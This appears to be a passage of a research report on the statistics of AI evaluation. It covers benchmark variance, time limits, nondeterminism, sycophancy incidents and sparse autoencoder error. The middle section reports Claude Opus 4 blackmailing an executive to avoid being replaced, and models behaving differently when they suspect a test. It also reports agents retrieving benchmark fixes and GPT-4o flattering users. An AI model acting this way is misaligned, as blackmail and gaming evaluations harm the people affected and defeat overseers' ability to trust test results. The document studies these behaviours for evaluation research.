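An average can also combine two kinds of run without showing it. Suppose an agent passes a task half the time. Every run may have an even chance of passing, or half the runs may land on a slow server and always fail while the others always pass. If each run is assigned to a server independently, the number of passes has the same distribution in both cases, so repeating the runs won't distinguish them. The investigator needs to have recorded something else about each run, such as which server handled it.

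Researchers can detect the groups from the scores alone if whole batches of runs share the condition. The average of 100 independent pass-or-fail runs has a standard deviation of at most 5 percentage points. But if all of Monday's runs go to the slow server and all of Tuesday's to the fast one, the daily averages will swing between 0% and 100%. A spread between batch averages well above the limit for independent runs is good evidence that the runs in a batch share a cause.

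### Time and memory limits in coding benchmarks

Benchmark designers limit the time and memory an AI agent can use on a programming task. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study from February 2026 which found that infrastructure settings alone can shift coding agents' scores.

In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) measured such a shift on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They ran each of 13 models five times under the benchmark's time and memory limits and five times without them. The scores below are percentages of runs solved, each with a 95% margin of error of about 4 points.

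| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7 | 74.6 | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9 | 83.1 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1 | 80.7 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6 | 66.3 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8 | 42.5 | 0.7 |

Gupta and colleagues describe the gains as roughly 5 to 10 points, although six of the 13 models gained less than 5. The gains vary enough to change how models compare. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash scored about the same with the limits in place, but GPT-5.2 led by 8 points without them.

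Most of the gains came from a few tasks that repeatedly ran out of time under the limits and that the models solved reliably without them. The paper names five, including training a text classifier and getting the video game Doom to run on a different type of processor. Five tasks out of 89 account for 5.6 points, which is also the average gain over the 13 models. So the limits turned a few passes into failures rather than making the agents slightly worse at everything. Comparing the results task by task would have shown this.

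A time or memory limit can also add to the spread between runs. Installing software, waiting for the model's servers and retrying failed requests use up the agent's time, and running several tasks on one machine slows their downloads. *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of coding agents on 144 tasks, found that resource demand varied 20-fold between tasks and 1.8-fold between runs of the same task. A memory limit that falls inside that 1.8-fold range could stop one run but not another.

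Removing the limits altogether is not a good solution, because at some point extra resources change what the test measures. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0, they set a minimum for tasks whose limits were too tight. The limits had to be at least 1.5 times what a known correct solution and the grading program were seen to need, so that both would run reliably. Below this minimum, an agent may fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. Well above it, extra time mostly helps slow agents, so results depend less on how fast an agent solves problems and more on whether it can solve them at all.

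They tested this by raising the time limits up to 32-fold. At the normal limits, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2. Both are harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back. The longer limits closed most of that gap and cut a 30-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini to 5 points, which suggests the gaps arose mainly because Terminus-2 was slower. At the longest limits, most models rarely timed out, so their remaining failures were not due to a lack of time. The small Qwen 3.5 models still ran out of time.

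No multiple of the original time limit marks a clean boundary, because the same limit restricts different things for different models. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, the median GPT run spent 93 to 99% of its time waiting for the model under the shorter time limits, compared with 32 to 73% for Claude models. Slow servers at the model provider would probably hurt the GPT runs more, while a slow test machine would hurt the Claude runs more. Buchanan and colleagues recommend setting a minimum and reporting how sensitive the scores are to the limit.

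Their repairs also revealed failures unrelated to resources. They changed 28 of the 89 tasks, and pass rates on five of these rose from at most 15% to over 50%, mostly because the old grading programs had rejected valid solutions. Rerunning the old benchmark would not have exposed this mistake, since those solutions failed every time. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken.

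### Different answers at temperature zero

The same request often produces different answers even at temperature 0, where the answers should be identical, as Bjarnason and colleagues found in their agent runs. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced such differences to batching. Servers process requests from many users together, and the size of the batch affects the arithmetic.

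Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just over half that gap, so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. Adding the small numbers to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each addition rounds back down.

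*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that in fast software, the order of additions depends on the shape of the calculation, which depends on how many requests share the batch. The resulting rounding errors are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable words the model picks. In one of Yuan's examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one answer, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two answers differ from that word on, and in a long chain of reasoning they may reach different conclusions.

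Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 in 12 settings, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. In BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 30 AIME 2024 problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the settings. Switching to FP32, a 32-bit format with much smaller rounding errors, reduced the standard deviation to zero. On MATH500, the switch reduced it from 1.04 points to 0.12. The models that don't write out long reasoning varied less, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 1.9 points on AIME 2024 in BF16.

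The standard deviation of 9.15 points is a rough estimate from 12 settings. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the true value could be anywhere from about 6.5 to 15.5 points. The settings also differed by more than batch size, so the estimate probably overstates how much a score would change between two runs on the same machines.

One remedy is to calculate in FP32, which makes the rounding errors too small to change many words. This normally doubles the memory needed for the model's weights, so Yuan and colleagues wrote LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for the calculations. Another remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This stops other people's requests from affecting the results, but it makes the software slower.

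Knowing this cause does not make the spread informative about the model. The rounding errors follow fixed rules, but nobody has a practical way to predict which answers they will change, and they can correct a wrong answer as easily as spoil a right one. An evaluator who wants an average score can treat them as noise, and Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging over many randomly sampled runs when there is enough compute. But the effects of the settings may not cancel out when someone compares a new model on one cluster of machines with an old one on another.

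### Runs in which the model says the scenario is real

Anthropic's study of agentic misalignment (June 2025) tested whether models would harm the company they worked for. In one scenario, the model manages a fictional company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace it that afternoon. The researchers counted how often models used the affair to blackmail the executive.

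A model might behave differently if it suspects a test. To check this, the researchers added an instruction telling Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. They then ran the same prompt 500 times. The model said it was in a real deployment in 21.4% of the runs and in an evaluation in 64.8%, and it took no position in 13.8%. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it had called real and in 6.5% of those it had called an evaluation.

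These percentages correspond to 59 of 107 runs and 21 of 324. The gap of 48.6 points is nearly ten times its standard error, so it is not an accident of sampling. Taking the two groups together, the blackmail rate is 18.6%, which describes neither of them. The variance of this yes-or-no outcome is 0.151. The part between the groups is

$$0.248 \times 0.752 \times 0.486^2 \approx 0.044,$$

or 29% of the total. Since every run had the same prompt, a study that only repeated the test would have put all of this variance down to chance.

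The split is still only a correlation, because the researchers sorted the runs afterwards by what the model had written and did not control whether it called the scenario real. Concluding that the scenario is real may make blackmail more likely. But a chance turn early in the reasoning, such as dwelling on the threat of replacement, could lead to both. Or the model might already lean towards blackmail, and that could shape how it describes the situation. Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer, and says it can't be sure of any conclusion about what the model believes.

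The same study includes a cleaner comparison. Without the notice, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs when the replacement shared its goals and in 96% when it also had a conflicting goal. With the notice, the rate over all 500 runs was at most 30%, even counting every run without a stated position as blackmail. The researchers controlled whether the notice was there, so it very likely caused the drop. But it could have worked by raising suspicion, making the model deliberate longer, or reminding it that someone might be watching.

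Anthropic suggests that models may normally assume that a scenario is real. The blackmail rate was closest to the usual 86% in runs where the model called the scenario real, but the rate in those runs was still only 55%. To measure the effect of the conclusion itself, researchers would have to assign it, for example by starting the model's reasoning with a randomly chosen statement that the scenario is real or that it is a test, though this would control only what the model writes.

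The same split may be impossible for a model that calls almost every scenario a test, because too few runs would be left in the other group. A model that suspects it is being tested can also interfere with the evaluation. In its 2026 simulations, which cover 14 newer models including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, Anthropic treats a model's attempts to shape an evaluation against its instructions as a form of misalignment.

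Coding benchmarks show how far a correlation of this kind can be from the causal effect. The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro come from real software projects that have since fixed the bugs, and an agent can sometimes look up the fix instead of working it out. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, audited the runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max and found that 63% of its successes had retrieved the fix. Those successes made up about 55 points of the model's 87.1% score, but when Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access, the score fell by only 14 points, to 73.0%. The model could apparently have solved most of those tasks without looking up the fix.

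Sorting can also undercount a cause. Gupta and colleagues searched their logs for runs that displayed the exact bug fix and then solved the task. They found such runs in 4.67% of tasks for Claude Opus 4.6, but deleting the later project history lowered the model's score by 6.87 points, from 57.45% to 50.58%. The search missed less direct hints, such as messages that describe a later change.

### Degraded answers from Claude in 2025

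A spread in results that has a cause may first appear as scattered complaints. In early September 2025, Anthropic began investigating reports that some of its Claude models were giving worse answers. According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company had identified the root causes and deployed a fix for each by September 12, and one of the issues had also affected Claude Opus 3. Anthropic closed the incident on September 17 and published a postmortem on three bugs in its infrastructure.

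Complaints like these are easy to discount because users always get some bad answers, and a fault that affects only some requests leaves most people with nothing to report. With three faults at once, fixing one would leave many complaints, which could look like evidence that the fixed fault had not been a cause.

A routine test could have caught such a fault sooner if the company had split the results by server. Suppose there are 20 groups of servers, and a fault in one group lowers its share of correct answers from 80% to 40%. The average over all servers falls by only 2 points. If the company sends 2,000 test questions a day and each has an 80% chance of a correct answer, the daily average has a standard error of 0.9 points. An alarm that sounds whenever the average drops by 2 points would miss the fault on half the days, and would sound about once every eleven weeks when there was no fault.

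Splitting the same 2,000 questions evenly would send 100 to each group. The faulty group would then get about 40 right instead of 80. An alarm that sounds when any group gets 60 or fewer right would almost certainly catch the fault on the first day, and random variation would set it off less than once in 30 years. Splitting the results makes the alarm more sensitive and less prone to false alarms because the faulty group's score is no longer averaged with the others.

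This works only if the company guesses which condition to split the results by. For example, a test that sends short questions to every server could miss a fault that affects long conversations. Checking the results by server, request length, software version and many other conditions raises the chance of a false alarm, so each alarm would need a stricter threshold. Staff would also spend time investigating harmless differences between real servers, which this calculation leaves out.

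### The testers' unease about GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had a warning before the release, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release the update.

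Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were concerned about changes in tone and style, but none named sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive results, and it went with the results.

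The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

A larger A/B test would not have helped. If people give a thumbs-up to answers that flatter them, adding more users only gives stronger evidence that people like the model. OpenAI's early explanation is that the update had a related problem in training. It added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

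To test directly for sycophancy, researchers could ask a model each factual question twice, once neutrally and once with the user insisting on a wrong answer, and count how often the model gives up the right one. Running the test on both the old and the new version would show whether the update made the model more likely to give in. Because the test covers only agreement on facts, it might miss a model that encourages someone's anger. It also needs a threshold for blocking an update, and a strict one would sometimes block an update that only made the model more polite.

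OpenAI could also have looked for the cause by taking one change at a time out of the finished update and retesting. The changes concerned user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things, and OpenAI says that each had looked beneficial by itself but that they may have caused the problem in combination. Removing them one at a time would have shown which ones mattered in combination, but it means training an extra model for each change, and it only helps if the tests measure sycophancy.

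The easiest check would have been to measure the testers' unease with a blind comparison. Ten testers could each compare the old and new versions without knowing which was which, and OpenAI could delay the release if at least eight preferred the old one's behaviour. If there were no real difference, eight or more would prefer the old version by chance 5.5% of the time. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and at that rate chance alone would cause a needless delay about once every four years. If the new version were bad enough that each tester had an 80% chance of preferring the old one, the check would catch the problem about two times in three.

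False alarms would probably be more common than that, because testers can reliably dislike a change that does no harm. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and without that record nobody can tell how much weight their impressions deserved this time. Still, looking into them might have delayed the launch by a few days, about as long as the flawed update was in use. OpenAI now says it will block a launch because of such impressions even when the A/B results look good.

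## Testing whether a sparse autoencoder's error can be predicted

Repeated runs help with benchmark scores but not with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose error on a given activation never changes. For an activation $x$ of $d$ numbers and a dictionary of $m$ latents, with $m$ much larger than $d$, an SAE computes

$$\text{hidden}(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \text{Sae}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{hidden}(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

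The encoder, on the left, gives each latent a strength, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest strengths, and a JumpReLU SAE keeps those above a learned threshold. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make the squared length of the error small while keeping few latents active. A typical SAE might have 16,000 latents, with about 60 active at a time.

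The activation fully determines the SAE error, so a second copy of the SAE would predict it perfectly. The error can therefore be noise only in the sense that it has no structure worth learning. Researchers have tested this by trying to predict the error with much simpler models, mostly linear ones. Many of these predictions succeed, but their success is harder to interpret.

### Why larger dictionaries leave an error

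The question arose when Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured how the error of TopK SAEs depends on the number of latents $n$ and the number $k$ that are active at once. For one layer of GPT-4, they found that this formula fits well:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

$L$ is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation. With 32 active latents, the formula gives an FVU of 0.36 for a million latents and 0.30 for 16 million. The second term is 0.20 and does not depend on the number of latents, $n$, so according to the formula no dictionary with 32 active latents could have an FVU below 0.20.

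The floor surprised Gao and colleagues. Language models have one because text is partly unpredictable, but a large enough SAE could in principle have a latent for every activation and reconstruct them all. To test whether Gaussian noise, one of their suggested explanations, could produce the floor, they trained SAEs on random Gaussian data with 768 numbers per example. The error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.04}$, where $n$ is the dictionary size, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ for activations of similar size from GPT-2 small. At those rates, halving the error takes a dictionary 14 times as large for GPT-2 and 33 million times as large for noise. The error from a noise component would therefore fall so slowly that it would look like a floor over any range of sizes that people can train.

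That makes noise a possible explanation, but a sparse dictionary also has trouble capturing other things. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that when variation spreads evenly over $D$ directions, a TopK SAE with one latent per direction and $K$ active at a time captures at most about $K \ln D / D$ of it. For an SAE with 60 active latents on Google's Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 directions, that is 14%. The SAE loses the rest because the variation is dense, and would do so even if every direction carried useful information.

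Curvature in the data can also cause error, because a few active latents span a flat space and so fit a curved surface badly. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) varied curvature and the number of dimensions independently across 150 synthetic data sets. Their SAEs reconstructed the 13 flat data sets almost perfectly, so noise is an unlikely explanation for the errors on the others. Among data sets with at least seven dimensions, curvature alone explained 51% of the variation in the largest dictionary's error, and the number of dimensions alone explained 23%.

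There is less evidence from real activations. Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor for only three layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. In both models, layers with more curvature and more dimensions had higher floors. If every order were equally likely, this pattern would appear in both models by chance one time in 36. The team also leaves open whether the error would persist with an infinitely large dictionary.

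### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues examined the error of public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each and dropped the first 200 positions of each passage, which SAEs reconstruct more easily. That left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions to 150,000 of them and tested the regressions on the other 97,000, so the results below do not come from overfitting.

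They first tried to predict the size of the error. A regression from the activation to the squared length of its SAE error explained 70 to 95% of the variance in most layers, though less in the first few and the last few. Simpler predictors, such as the identity of the token or the length of the activation, did considerably worse except in the earliest layers. So the SAE does much worse on some activations than on others, and one can predict which from the activation itself.

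Next they predicted the error itself, which is a list of thousands of numbers, by finding the matrix $B$ that makes $Bx$ as close as possible to $\text{SaeError}(x)$. $R^2$, the share of variance explained, ranged from 15 to 72% and was lower for larger dictionaries. $B$ did more than correct the length of the SAE reconstructions, which for Gemma were about 10% shorter than the original activations. Its predictions had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activations. If $B$ had only corrected length, the two would have pointed in the same direction, with a cosine similarity near 1.

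A small SAE's errors also predicted a larger one's. For SAEs of the same layer with about 60 active latents, multiplying the small SAE's squared error on each token by the same constant gave a good prediction of the large SAE's squared error. The prediction became worse as the difference in size grew. A developer can therefore use a small SAE to find text on which a large one will do badly, without training the large one.

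The regression on the error itself splits the error into a linear part, $Bx$, and a nonlinear part, $\text{SaeError}(x) - Bx$. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear part stayed at roughly the same fraction of the activation's variance as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active latents was fixed. In other layers it fell slightly. For example, if a larger dictionary lowers the FVU from 0.30 to 0.25 and the linearly predictable share of the error falls from 50% to 40%, the nonlinear part is 0.15 of the variance in both cases, and the whole improvement comes from the linear part. People often call SAE error dark matter, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that publications use this name for several quantities, so a figure may refer to the whole error or only one part.

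Engels and colleagues suggest that an SAE error has three sources:

- Concepts that the dictionary has not learned. A larger dictionary would contain more of them.
- Dense components of the activation, which might be noise or might be information that a sparse code cannot represent.
- Mistakes that the SAE introduces itself, for example by giving a latent the wrong strength.

They suspect that the linear part of the error consists mostly of missing concepts and dense components, and the nonlinear part mostly of mistakes the SAE introduces. If so, much of the nonlinear part is a product of the SAE and contains no information about the language model.

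### What the two parts contain

To check whether the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ, the researchers trained a new SAE on each. Both parts came from one SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where they were about equally large. The SAE trained on the linear part left 0.54 of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear part left 0.59. The latents from the linear part were about 5 percentage points more interpretable, as measured by how well another language model could predict their activity from a written explanation. When the researchers added either part back to the reconstruction inside the model, the model's loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size.

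These differences are in the expected direction but small. They come from one original SAE and one new SAE per part, so it isn't clear how much of the gap would remain after retraining with other seeds. The new SAE's ability to explain 41% of the nonlinear part is perhaps more interesting. The theoretical limit for evenly spread noise is 14% with 60 active latents, but real errors vary more in some directions than in others, which makes them easier to reconstruct. A fair comparison would be to train an SAE on Gaussian noise with the same variances and correlations as the nonlinear part. If that SAE also explained about 41%, the result for the nonlinear part would not be evidence of concepts.

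Another of their tests uses the length of each part. Suppose a vector $v$ is a sum of concepts whose directions $y_i$ are perpendicular, and each concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength $s_i$. Take $a = \sum_i s_i y_i$, with the sum running over all concepts. Then

$$a \cdot v = \sum_{i\ \text{present}} s_i^2 = \|v\|^2,$$

so a linear regression can predict the squared length perfectly. Engels and colleagues found that the squared length of the whole activation was almost perfectly predictable, and that the length of the nonlinear part was notably less predictable than that of the linear part. This supports their view that the nonlinear part contains fewer missing concepts.

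The length test can barely detect noise, however. The squared length of Gaussian noise spread evenly over 3,584 directions varies by only about 2.4% from one activation to the next, because thousands of small contributions average out. If half of an SAE's error were such noise and the other half missing concepts, nearly all the variation in the error's length would come from the concepts. A regression could then predict that length very well even though half of the error was noise. The 70 to 95% figures show that something about the text governs how much the SAE misses, but they don't measure how much of the error is meaningful.

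### Pure noise is also predictable

The regression on the error itself has a more serious problem. Suppose that in some direction the activation is $x = s + \varepsilon$, where $s$ is signal and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise. The SAE recovers the signal perfectly and drops the noise, so its error is exactly $\varepsilon$. The best linear prediction of this error from the activation has

$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}.$$

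If the noise has a quarter of the signal's variance, $R^2$ is $0.25/1.25$, or 20%. The prediction works even though there is no missing concept to find, because the noise is part of the activation, so an unusually large $x$ tends to come with an unusually large $\varepsilon$.

With several directions, noise can be much more predictable than this. Suppose the signal again has four times the total variance of the noise, but lies in only a tenth of the directions, while the noise is spread evenly over all directions. In the other nine tenths, the activation is only noise, so the regression predicts the error there perfectly. Overall $R^2$ is about 90%, even though the SAE has again captured all the signal and its FVU is still 20%.

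If an SAE drops only independent noise, $R^2$ equals the FVU when the signal-to-noise ratio is the same in every direction, and is higher otherwise. An $R^2$ below the FVU would therefore mean that this kind of noise isn't the whole explanation. A high $R^2$ rules out very little, and noise could produce the range of 15 to 72% that Engels and colleagues measured.

The name "nonlinear error" can mislead in a similar way. In the one-direction example, the regression predicts $0.2x$, so what it leaves over is

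$$\varepsilon - 0.2(s + \varepsilon) = 0.8\,\varepsilon - 0.2\,s.$$

This is nonlinear error by the definition above, though no nonlinear process produced it. A fifth of its variance comes from the signal, which is present only because of the subtraction. Engels and colleagues report that the SAE's reconstruction predicts 50% of the variance of the nonlinear error, and they rightly warn that this may be misleading, since they calculated that error partly from the reconstruction.

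Their simulations agree with the calculation. They treated the output of a real SAE as the original activation, so the data consisted entirely of known latents. They hid some of these latents to imitate concepts that a smaller dictionary lacks, and added Gaussian noise to either the activation or the reconstruction. Their estimate of the dense component tracked noise in the activation (correlation 0.98), and their estimate of introduced mistakes tracked noise in the reconstruction (correlation 0.90). So the method can distinguish the two kinds of noise when the latents resemble real ones, but it counts noise in the activation as dense structure and can't show whether that structure is meaningful. In another simulation, which used random directions in place of SAE latents, the method gave wrong estimates even without added noise.

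### Tests that noise would fail

Since noise can pass the linear test, a better test would look for something that independent noise can't do.

One option is to train a dictionary better suited to the text and see whether it learns part of the error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes SAEs for Gemma 2 9B trained only on clinical text. On such text, they left a smaller error than general-purpose SAEs did, and a linear regression could predict less of that error. We would expect this if the general SAEs lacked latents for medical concepts and the specialised ones had learned them. Training on medical text would not make random noise easier to learn. The specialised SAEs still left an error, and a larger share of it was nonlinear.

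It also helps to predict the error from information that doesn't contain the activation's noise, such as a label for the passage's language or topic. If labels predict the error on new text and shuffled labels do not, the error contains information about the language or topic. Engels and colleagues instead used SAE reconstructions of three earlier components that add up to the layer-20 activation. These predicted 6 to 10% of the total error and 4 to 14% of the nonlinear part. The components' raw outputs would have been less convincing predictors, because any noise in them carries into the layer-20 activation, whereas a reconstruction should have lost most of it. The results are evidence that the error has some structure, but they leave most of it unexplained.

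Trying a better encoder can show whether the error comes from the SAE's dictionary or only from how the SAE uses it. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder fixed and searched for a better combination of latents for each activation, without using more latents. This lowered the FVU by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Encoder mistakes that this search could correct therefore don't seem to explain much of the nonlinear part.

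### Latents that are active on many tokens

When guessing about the floor, Gao grouped denser structure with Gaussian noise. Some dense structure ends up in SAE dictionaries, where researchers can examine it more easily than in the error. SAEs are trained to have latents that are rarely active, but many have some that are active on 10 to 50% of tokens. These dense latents are hard to interpret from examples and often come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Gao and colleagues found such pairs in GPT-2 small and guessed that failed optimisation caused them.

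In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found the directions of its dense latents, and removed those directions from the activations. Then they trained a new SAE on what was left. If the training procedure produced dense latents regardless of the data, the new SAE should have had about as many as before, but it had almost none. As a control, they removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents and trained another SAE, which still had plenty of dense latents. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not eliminate dense latents.

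This is good evidence that the activations contain dense directions, but it does not by itself show that the directions mean anything, since a direction with a lot of random variation might also produce a latent that is active much of the time. Sun and colleagues therefore looked for what the latents track. Some track a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or passage. At layer 25, a fifth of the dense latents promote or suppress words that begin with a particular letter. Others have little direct effect on which word comes next but help control how confident the prediction is. Removing the direction of one of these changed the spread of the model's probabilities far more than removing randomly chosen directions did.

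A dense code makes sense for information like this because a model has to track its position in a sentence at every token, whereas a topic can be absent. Some developers add a training penalty to discourage dense latents. For latents that track position or confidence, this penalty may push useful information into the SAE error, where it is easier to mistake for noise. Still, Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of several sparse concepts.

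A simple explanation for the opposite pairs is that a latent's strength cannot be negative, so one latent can represent movement along a line in only one direction. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, worked out the best code for a quantity that varies along a line. If the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time, one latent is enough. Otherwise, the best code uses two latents with opposite directions. The pairs are therefore what successful optimisation would produce, contrary to the earlier guess.

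### Concepts that an optimal dictionary leaves out

Dorrell shows why a well-trained SAE's error may still contain something to learn. He studied an idealised dictionary that minimises the squared error plus $2\lambda$ times the total strength of the active latents, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours sparse codes. At an optimum, no small change to any latent's activity can reduce this sum, which limits what the error can contain.

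Take a latent with direction $\hat{w}$ and a missing concept with direction $u$, both of length 1. Let $\bar{s}$ be the concept's strength minus its average and $\sigma_s^2$ its variance. The dictionary can be at an optimum only if

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_s^2}\min \bar{s} \;\le\; -\hat{w}\cdot u \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_s^2}\max \bar{s},$$

where the minimum and maximum cover only the activations on which the latent is off. The product $\hat{w}\cdot u$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions.

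Suppose the missing concept is present in 1% of activations, with strength 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Then $\bar{s}$ is 0.99 when the concept is present and −0.01 when it is absent, and the variance is 0.0099. If the concept is unrelated to the latent, it will sometimes be present and sometimes absent while the latent is off. The limits are then −0.101 and 10, so the concept can stay in the error as long as its cosine similarity with the latent is at most 0.101. This condition is easy to meet, because the cosine similarity of two random directions in 3,584 dimensions is typically around 0.02.

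Now suppose the latent represents dogs and the missing concept is labradors. Labradors are always absent when the dog latent is off, so the minimum and the maximum are both −0.01. The cosine similarity would have to be exactly 0.101, which is very unlikely. An optimal dictionary with a dog latent therefore can't leave labradors in its error, even if the two directions are perpendicular. The dog latent is already on for every labrador, so training can adjust its strength there without activating it anywhere new. To capture an unrelated concept, the latent would have to activate in many other places, and the penalty would outweigh the improvement in reconstruction.

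So a concept can remain in the error of a perfectly optimised dictionary because it is unrelated to everything the dictionary has learned. This assumes the dictionary is full. Dorrell shows that if there were room for another latent, adding one would help as long as at least one activation had an error longer than $\lambda$. In this example, the missing concept alone has a strength of ten times $\lambda$.

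The theory gives necessary conditions, so a dictionary can satisfy them and still not be optimal. It also leaves out the encoder, which limits how well a real SAE can choose its latents. Dorrell tested the conditions on SAEs for GPT-2 small that were trained on web pages. When he ran these SAEs on code, the clearest violations of the condition on the error involved latents that had tracked formatting in web text and now responded to spaces and indentation. The error on code contained structure that a dictionary trained on code could have captured. This is a reason to be slower to call a general-purpose SAE's error noise when using it to monitor a coding agent than when using it on the kind of text it was trained on.

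## Testing whether the error affects what the model does

An SAE error can have a clear pattern without affecting what the model writes, because later layers may not use that part of the activation. Even a small, unpredictable error may change an answer. To find out which errors matter, researchers remove the error and check whether the output changes.

They run the model on some text and record the probability $P(v)$ that it gives to each possible next token $v$. Then they run it on the same text again, but at one layer they replace the activation $x$ with its reconstruction $\text{Sae}(x)$, let the later layers continue from there, and record the new probabilities $Q(v)$. The two runs differ only by the SAE error, so the error must have caused any change in the output. A common measure of that change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

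$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. If the original model gives three words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the altered model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the KL divergence is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.027.$$

Researchers also measure the rise in loss, which depends only on the probability of the word that actually came next. If the text in this example continued with the third word, the loss would not change, even though the other two probabilities had shifted.

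Neither number means much by itself. Almost any change to an activation moves the output a little, so researchers need a null comparison, such as a meaningless change of the same size.

### A finding that depended on the null comparison

In 2024 Wes Gurnee ran this test on GPT-2 small with about two million tokens of text. For each activation, he measured the length of the SAE error, then added a vector of the same length in a uniformly random direction to the original activation. The SAE error shifted the output probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vector, depending on the layer. The gap did not come from a few outliers, and it remained when he changed the activation of only one token. He also could not explain it by the tendency of SAE reconstructions to be too short. He concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, and that reducing the reconstruction error further might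 not make them more faithful to the model.

These ratios are only as good as the random vectors in the denominator. For a small change $\delta$, the KL divergence is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}F\delta$, where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. Let $\varepsilon$ be the length of the change, $d$ the number of dimensions and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of real activations, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The average effect of a random vector is then roughly

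$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{tr}(F)}{d} \quad\text{(uniform)}, \qquad \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{tr}(F\Sigma)}{\text{tr}(\Sigma)} \quad\text{(matched to } \Sigma),$$

where $\text{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Uniform vectors give every direction the same weight, while matched vectors favour the directions in which activations vary most. If the output also depends mostly on those directions, uniform vectors spend most of their length where the model hardly responds.

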